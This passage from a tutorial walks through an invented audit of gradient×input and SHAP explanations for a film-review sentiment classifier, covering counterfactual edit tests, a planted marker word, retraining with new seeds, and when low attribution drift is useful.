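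In the invented audit, the average rank drift between the classifier and five fully random copies is 0.90, and the top two words match about as often as chance would predict, so the explainer passes. An explainer that produced fresh noise each time would also pass, but it could never have shown low drift. Together, the two results rule out both a constant explainer and a purely random one, but they don't show that the explainer picks the right words.

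### Making edits that change the right answer

Deleting a highlighted word breaks the text, but replacing it can leave a natural sentence with a different correct label, as when "dull" becomes "gripping". If an explanation that highlights "dull" is right, this edit should flip the model's answer. The share of such edits that flip the answer is the model's counterfactual responsiveness. The developer also needs control edits that change neither the highlighted words nor the correct answer, such as changing an actor's name, because otherwise a model that changes its answer after any edit would pass. Someone who hasn't seen the explanations should confirm the new labels.

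The invented developer edits the highlighted opinions in 200 of the probe reviews and sets a pass mark of 85 per cent in advance.

| Reviews | Edited | Answer flips as the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a printed running time | 160 | 148 (92.5%) |
| With a printed running time | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| All | 200 | 152 (76%) |

After the control edits, the answer stays the same in 194 of 200 cases, so the classifier isn't just sensitive to any change. The explanation fails overall, and 36 of the 48 failures have a running time at the end. If the developer hadn't looked at the failures one by one, they might have concluded that the explanation was generally mediocre.

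The deletion test could have revealed this problem if its results had been split. The average comprehensiveness was 0.41, but it was 0.50 for the 400 reviews without a running time and 0.05 for the 100 with one.

A small model shows how an attribution can miss evidence that decides the answer. Suppose the score for "negative" is the larger of two numbers, 4 for "dull" and 3 for the running time, and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score of s. With both present, the score is 4 and the probability is 0.98. A slight change to the running time doesn't change the score, so gradient×input gives "dull" all of the attribution. If an editor replaces "dull" with "gripping", the score falls to 3 and the probability to 0.95, so the answer stays "negative". The attribution correctly identifies "dull" as the word that sets the original score, but it omits the running time, which sets the score once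 "dull" is removed.

A pass would also have been limited evidence for the explanation. An edit can introduce new evidence, and a very strong word such as "masterpiece" might outweigh a running time that would have decided a closer case. The test also covers only the kinds of edit the developer thought of. If the probe set had contained no running times, the score would have been about 92 per cent.

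### Planting a shortcut

The developer now suspects that the model uses a shortcut the explainer doesn't show. To test whether the explainer can show shortcuts, the developer needs a model with a known one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes pictures that contain both a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good explainer should highlight the digit for the first model and the shape for the second. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, which suggests that its failure in the original check depended partly on the task.

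For text, the developer can add a marker word to some of the training data and then fine-tune a copy of the model on that data, as Dhayalkar did. Before looking at attributions, the developer has to confirm that the copy uses the marker. Otherwise, a low attribution to the marker could be correct.

In the invented audit, the developer adds the made-up word "zeltic" to 80 per cent of the negative training reviews. Inserting it into 100 positive test reviews changes the copy's answer to "negative" in 90 of them, so the copy clearly relies on it. Gradient×input ranks "zeltic" among the top two words in 86 of these 90, but in only 30 of 100 negative reviews with the word inserted. The explainer therefore usually misses the shortcut when the word agrees with the rest of the review, as it does in the probe set.

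A different explainer may do better. In the small model above, integrated gradients from an all-zero input would also assign the whole score to "dull", because "dull" has the larger number along the whole path. SHAP would divide the score of 4 into 2.5 for "dull" and 1.5 for the running time, since it also counts what each would contribute without the other. The developer therefore runs SHAP on the marked negative reviews, and "zeltic" is now in the top two for 81 of 100. On the original classifier, SHAP puts the running time in the top two for 74 of the 100 reviews that have one.

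Passing this check would show that the explainer can reveal one kind of shortcut in one copy, not that the original model has no shortcuts. A rare word is also about the easiest shortcut to highlight, and Dhayalkar acknowledges that real ones may be subtler. If a classifier relied on a review's length or formality, there would be no single word for an explainer to pick out.

### Retraining with new seeds

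Last, the developer checks whether the audit's findings are specific to this checkpoint or hold for the training procedure in general. This means repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds, then checking whether the explanations fall into separate groups and whether the models behave alike. An average over seeds is not enough to show this. For example, Dhayalkar reports the mean and spread of accuracy over his three seeds, but not whether the three runs relied on the same words.

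The hypothetical developer fine-tunes ten more models, all with about the same accuracy. Their gradient×input explanations correlate closely with the original model's, and the top words in every run are opinions such as "dull". But on reviews that mention a running time, seven of the new models fail the edit test, as the original did, and three pass. The explanations agree because gradient×input doesn't detect this difference between the models.

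Repeating the edit test on each new model is therefore more informative than comparing attributions. Even if all ten runs had behaved the same way, they could have missed a rare alternative, and they could all have learned the same shortcut from their shared training data.

### The verdict on the invented classifier

| Claim about the gradient×input explanation | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
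| It has stopped changing | Supported | Drift of 0.03, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.90 |
| It reflects what drives the output | Supported for reviews without a running time, incomplete for the rest | Comprehensiveness of 0.50 and 0.05 |
| It matches the reasons people give | Supported | F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.12 for random words |
| It predicts behaviour on edited inputs | Supported for reviews without a running time, false for the rest | 92.5% and 10% of answers flip as predicted |

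A single grade for this explanation would be misleading. The developer can tell users that the highlighted words are a good guide to the classifier's verdict on most reviews, but that changing those words will usually not change the verdict if the review includes a running time. Drift and human alignment, the two easiest properties to check, did not reveal this exception.

The obvious fix is to remove running times from the training data and fine-tune again. The new model would need its own edit test. Using one of the three retrained models that passed would be quicker, but each passed on only 40 reviews, and their training data still contained the shortcut.

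### When low drift is useful by itself

When drift is low, a developer can save computing time by running slow explainers at fewer checkpoints. SHAP may need a thousand runs of the model to explain one review, so 500 reviews at 40 checkpoints would take 20 million runs. The developer could instead track gradient×input drift, which takes far less computation, at every checkpoint and compute SHAP at only three, one before the drift falls and two well apart in the flat stretch. That would take 1.5 million SHAP runs. Two late checkpoints are needed because low drift under one explainer doesn't guarantee low drift under another. If their SHAP values agree, there is little reason to compute the ones in between. Waiting for low drift also helps avoid asking annotators to judge explanations that will be out of date an epoch later.

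A developer can also use a drift curve to decide when to repeat the edit test. If drift has been flat for several epochs and jumps after a change in the training data, it is time to repeat the test, though the jump doesn't show whether the new explanation is better or worse. The explanation doesn't have to be fully faithful for this purpose, but it does have to change when the model's use of evidence changes. The planted shortcut shows a case where it might not, because a model could gradually come to rely on running times as a backup for "dull" without any jump in the gradient×input curve.
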